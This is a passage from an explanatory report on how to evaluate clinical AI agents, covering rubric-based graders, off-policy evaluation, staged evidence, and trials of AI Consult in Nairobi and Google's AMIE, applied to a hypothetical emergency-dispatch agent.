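The statistic also depends on how varied the answers are. Suppose the disagreement has a variance of 1. If the answers have a variance of 4, the correlation is 0.8. If training makes the answers more alike and their variance falls to 0.5, the correlation drops to 0.33, although the grader hasn't changed. A dispatch centre should therefore repeat the check on the trained agent's calls.

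Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the rubric is right. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement criterion by criterion, so the experts seem to have applied RubricsTree's list. Two people can agree completely on whether an agent asked about sweating without considering whether it should also have asked about an aneurysm. The two panels were only "mostly disjoint", and the descriptions of their physicians match, so the only physician who checked the grader may have helped write the criteria. The model that picks the criteria matched experts' choices 80.6% of the time, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it may skip rare but safety-critical criteria.

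Experts can also all miss the same problem. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) offered extra laboratory tests to patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Of the 449 patients in the anaemia analysis, 10.9% had symptoms and an abnormal result. For nearly all of these patients (10.0% of the total), the physician had not ordered the test. A grader that agreed perfectly with these physicians would have marked every omission as correct, though some cases may have been too mild to matter.

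A useful way to test a grader without experts is to make the agent's input worse and check whether the score of its answer falls. When Zhang and colleagues gave the agent false health data, RubricsTree's score fell in 97% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of question, compared with 49% to 58% for the older method. When they removed important care instructions instead, RubricsTree's score fell in only 63% to 76% of cases. The grader may be worse at detecting omissions, or the agent may sometimes have answered just as well without the instructions.

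### Blind review of the whole result

Reviewers who judge a call without the rubric can object to something no criterion covers, such as ten minutes of questioning. When model graders reviewed medical answers without a rubric, they sometimes preferred the untrained model's answers. Human reviewers should not have written the rubric or know which agent handled the call. Even then, their judgement depends on what the record contains.

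Abaluck and colleagues' study shows how much this can matter. A community health worker examined each patient, wrote a care plan, and revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both plans without being told which was which. For 59 patients, academic physicians also rated both plans from the written notes and test results alone. The intervals in the table are approximate, calculated from the paper's standard errors.

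| Who judged the plans | Patients | Change in share of plans with an error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic physicians, from the record | 59 | −15.8 points | −24 to −7 |
| Physicians who had examined the same patients | 59 | −3.6 points | −13 to +6 |
| Physicians who had examined the patients, main sample | 450 | −0.9 points | −4 to +2 |

The academics saw a clear improvement, but the physicians who had met the patients saw little or none. Much of the difference seems to come from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the feedback led to extra care. The academics had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better, while the treating physicians may have known that some patients were unlikely to keep up the treatment. The study doesn't show which group was right, and because it included only 59 patients, part of the gap could be due to chance.

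The health workers reported that the feedback helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, but the laboratory results were less encouraging. After the feedback, they ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and they didn't detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions. A reviewer who reads only an agent's call notes is in much the same position as the academics, so a dispatch centre should at least have its reviewers listen to the recordings.

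### Estimating results from past records

A dispatch centre with thousands of old calls might hope to find out how an agent would have done without letting it answer the telephone. Off-policy evaluation attempts this by using decisions made under one policy to estimate the results of another. Its simplest form, importance sampling, is the reweighting that left two language-model sepsis policies with an effective sample of about two patients each. Each past call gets the weight

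$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here *b* is the probability that dispatchers would take the recorded action in that situation, and π is the probability that the new agent would. Multiplying each call's outcome by its weight and averaging gives an estimate of the agent's results. If dispatchers ask about an aneurysm in 20% of calls of a certain kind and the agent always asks, each of those calls in which the dispatcher asked counts five times and the rest don't count.

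The weights multiply over a series of decisions. Suppose the centre has 1,000 calls with five decisions each, and the agent always makes the same choice in a given situation.

| How often dispatchers made the agent's choice | Calls that match all five choices | Weight of each matching call |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | About 590 | 1.7 |
| 50% | About 31 | 32 |
| 20% | Probably none | 3,125 |

The estimate is therefore most reliable for an agent that does what dispatchers already do. For a very different agent, more records may not help because, as Zhao notes, even millions of records can contain almost no evidence about a rare action in a rare situation.

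Engineers can instead train a model to predict what would have happened. This produces an estimate for any agent, but the predictions are less reliable for choices that dispatchers rarely made. "Doubly robust" methods combine prediction with weighting. Zhao recommends reporting at least two kinds of estimate, along with the effective sample size and how far the agent departs from past practice. Close agreement between the estimates is only mildly reassuring, because they can share assumptions, such as that the records contain the reasons for past decisions.

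A new policy can also create situations that were rare under the old one. If an agent asks twice as many questions, more callers may panic or hang up, and the old calls contain little evidence about what the agent would do next.

### From an estimate to a trusted intervention

Zhao's "evidence ladder" has six stages between defining a problem and relying on a policy in routine care. The examples here apply them to an emergency-call agent.

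| Stage | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the objective fit the clinical problem? | Dispatchers and patients review the reward and the fixed safety rules |
| Identification | Can past records support the comparison? | Engineers check whether the records include which crews were free |
| Estimation | Does the agent seem better than current practice? | Analysts compare it with the existing protocol and report intervals |
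| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Engineers vary the reward, the number of crews and the mix of callers |
| Prospective study | Does the system help in real work? | The agent runs silently, then advises dispatchers, then enters a controlled trial |
| Lifecycle monitoring | Does the benefit last? | The centre tracks outcomes and overrides, and retests after major changes |

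A later stage doesn't replace an earlier one. For example, a trial can't make up for an objective that omits something callers need, because the trial may measure the same incomplete objective. Zhao also argues that the evidence should be stronger when an action takes effect immediately or can't be reversed, and that every study should state the highest stage it reached, so a study with only a good off-policy estimate would report an early stage.

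Zhao treats testing small changes to the reward as a main analysis. Engineers change a weight or the period over which outcomes count, retrain the agent, and compare its decisions. Comparing scores would be misleading because each version of the reward has its own scale.

Suppose the reward penalizes a missed emergency 20 times as heavily as tying up an advanced crew. The best policy then sends an advanced crew when the risk is above 5%. If the ratio rises to 25, the threshold falls to 4%. If 300 of every 1,000 callers have an estimated risk of 4.5%, this change sends 300 more advanced crews. If only three callers have that risk, the exact ratio hardly matters. Murphy and Saenz's blood-thinner agent was similarly sensitive to how much credit it got for reducing uncertainty. When a disputed trade-off strongly affects the policy, Zhao prefers showing the range of possible policies to choosing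 one set of weights.

### Trials of an adviser in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested a tool called AI Consult in two large studies. Clinical officers, who have less training than physicians, provide most of the care. As they type their notes, AI Consult uses GPT-4o to look for errors and returns a green, yellow or red signal. They must acknowledge a red alert but can reject its advice, so the tool is an adviser rather than an autonomous agent.

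*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. In the comparison group, the tool recorded alerts but didn't show them to anyone. In the first month, clinicians who could see the alerts left only slightly fewer serious ones unresolved than those who couldn't. Penda responded with coaching and feedback. Tests of the model alone would not have shown that clinicians needed this support.

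Independent physicians rated a sample of 5,666 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult. GPT-4.1's grades showed larger reductions, of 19% and 22%, so relying on them would have exaggerated the benefit. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI Consult group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only about 38% of visits had follow-up data. OpenAI funded the study, helped analyse it and selected the physicians.

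Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported a later randomised trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Experts judged the main outcome, which was treatment failure within 14 days. An odds ratio above 1 favours the tool in the first three rows, and one below 1 favours it in the last.

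| Outcome | Patients | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts considered the diagnosis appropriate | 2,000 | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Experts considered the treatment plan appropriate | 2,000 | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| Patient reported high satisfaction | 826 | 1.02 | 0.70 to 1.49 |
| Treatment failed within 14 days | 9,347 | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |

Experts clearly preferred the records from clinicians with AI Consult, but patients were equally satisfied in both groups, and the trial didn't establish that fewer treatments failed with the tool. The unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult (2.2% against 2.0%), and the result favoured the tool only after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians. The adjustment is sensible, because one clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI Consult group but only 9% in the other group. Still, a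 result that changes direction when adjusted is weak evidence of a benefit.

The trial was too small to detect a modest effect. Its estimated effect ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. If the true odds ratio were 0.77, a trial would need roughly 27,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting it, even before accounting for each clinician treating many patients. Deaths and hospital admissions were even rarer, affecting 14 patients in the AI Consult group and 17 in the other.

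The improvement in care may also look larger than it was, because AI Consult prompts clinicians to complete their notes and the experts judged the notes. Experts rated 92% of 1,000 reviewed red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed only 19.5% of the alerts in full. The trial therefore measured how clinicians worked with the tool, and a system that acted alone could do better or worse.

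The 14-day follow-up may have been too short to show some benefits. A Nairobi clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her find an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. Such a defect might cause no trouble within 14 days, so a trial like this could count a visit as a success even if the clinician missed the defect.

### A trial of an agent that interviews patients

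AMIE, Google's conversational diagnostic system, is more like the agents trained with rubrics because it chooses its own questions. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), AMIE interviewed 100 adults by text before urgent appointments at a Boston clinic. A physician watched each conversation live and could stop it. AMIE's diagnoses were only suggestions for patients to discuss with their own clinician, and nobody used its treatment plans.

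The supervisors didn't have to stop any conversation, but with 100 patients, the true rate of stops could still be about 3%. AMIE's list included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases, with an interval of roughly 83% to 94%. Blinded evaluators found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of their diagnoses or in how appropriate and safe their treatment plans were. They rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective.

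The comparison with clinicians is hard to interpret. They received AMIE's transcript and suggested diagnoses before the appointment, so AMIE's suggestions could have influenced their lists. The suggestions could also have influenced the final diagnosis in the patient's chart, which the study treated as the correct answer. Patients reported high satisfaction, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether they fared better than they would have without AMIE. It also excluded anyone who needed emergency care, so it is a poor guide to how an agent would handle an emergency such as a ruptured aneurysm.

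### What a dispatch trial would need

The tests of DispatchMAS, ALLMTS and the Ethiopian planning tool relied on synthetic cases or model-written advice, so they are not comparable with the Nairobi trial.

A dispatch trial should randomise whole shifts or centres instead of individual calls. If an agent sends an advanced crew to one caller, fewer crews are left for the next, who might be in the comparison group. For the same reason, the trial would have to measure waiting times for every caller, including those whose calls the agent didn't handle.

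Even a large trial would be inconclusive because the emergencies are rare. At the rate in the Los Angeles study, a trial would need about 450,000 calls about abdominal pain to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of an agent that halved the share of patients who needed life-saving help before reaching hospital. A centre could more realistically measure how often crews at the scene found that a call had been given the wrong priority, and use staged calls to test how the agent handles a ruptured aneurysm.

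In a planning trial, researchers could randomly choose which districts use the tool first. They could then compare how many births took place in health facilities over the next few years, but they would have to wait much longer to learn whether the sites still suited the population.
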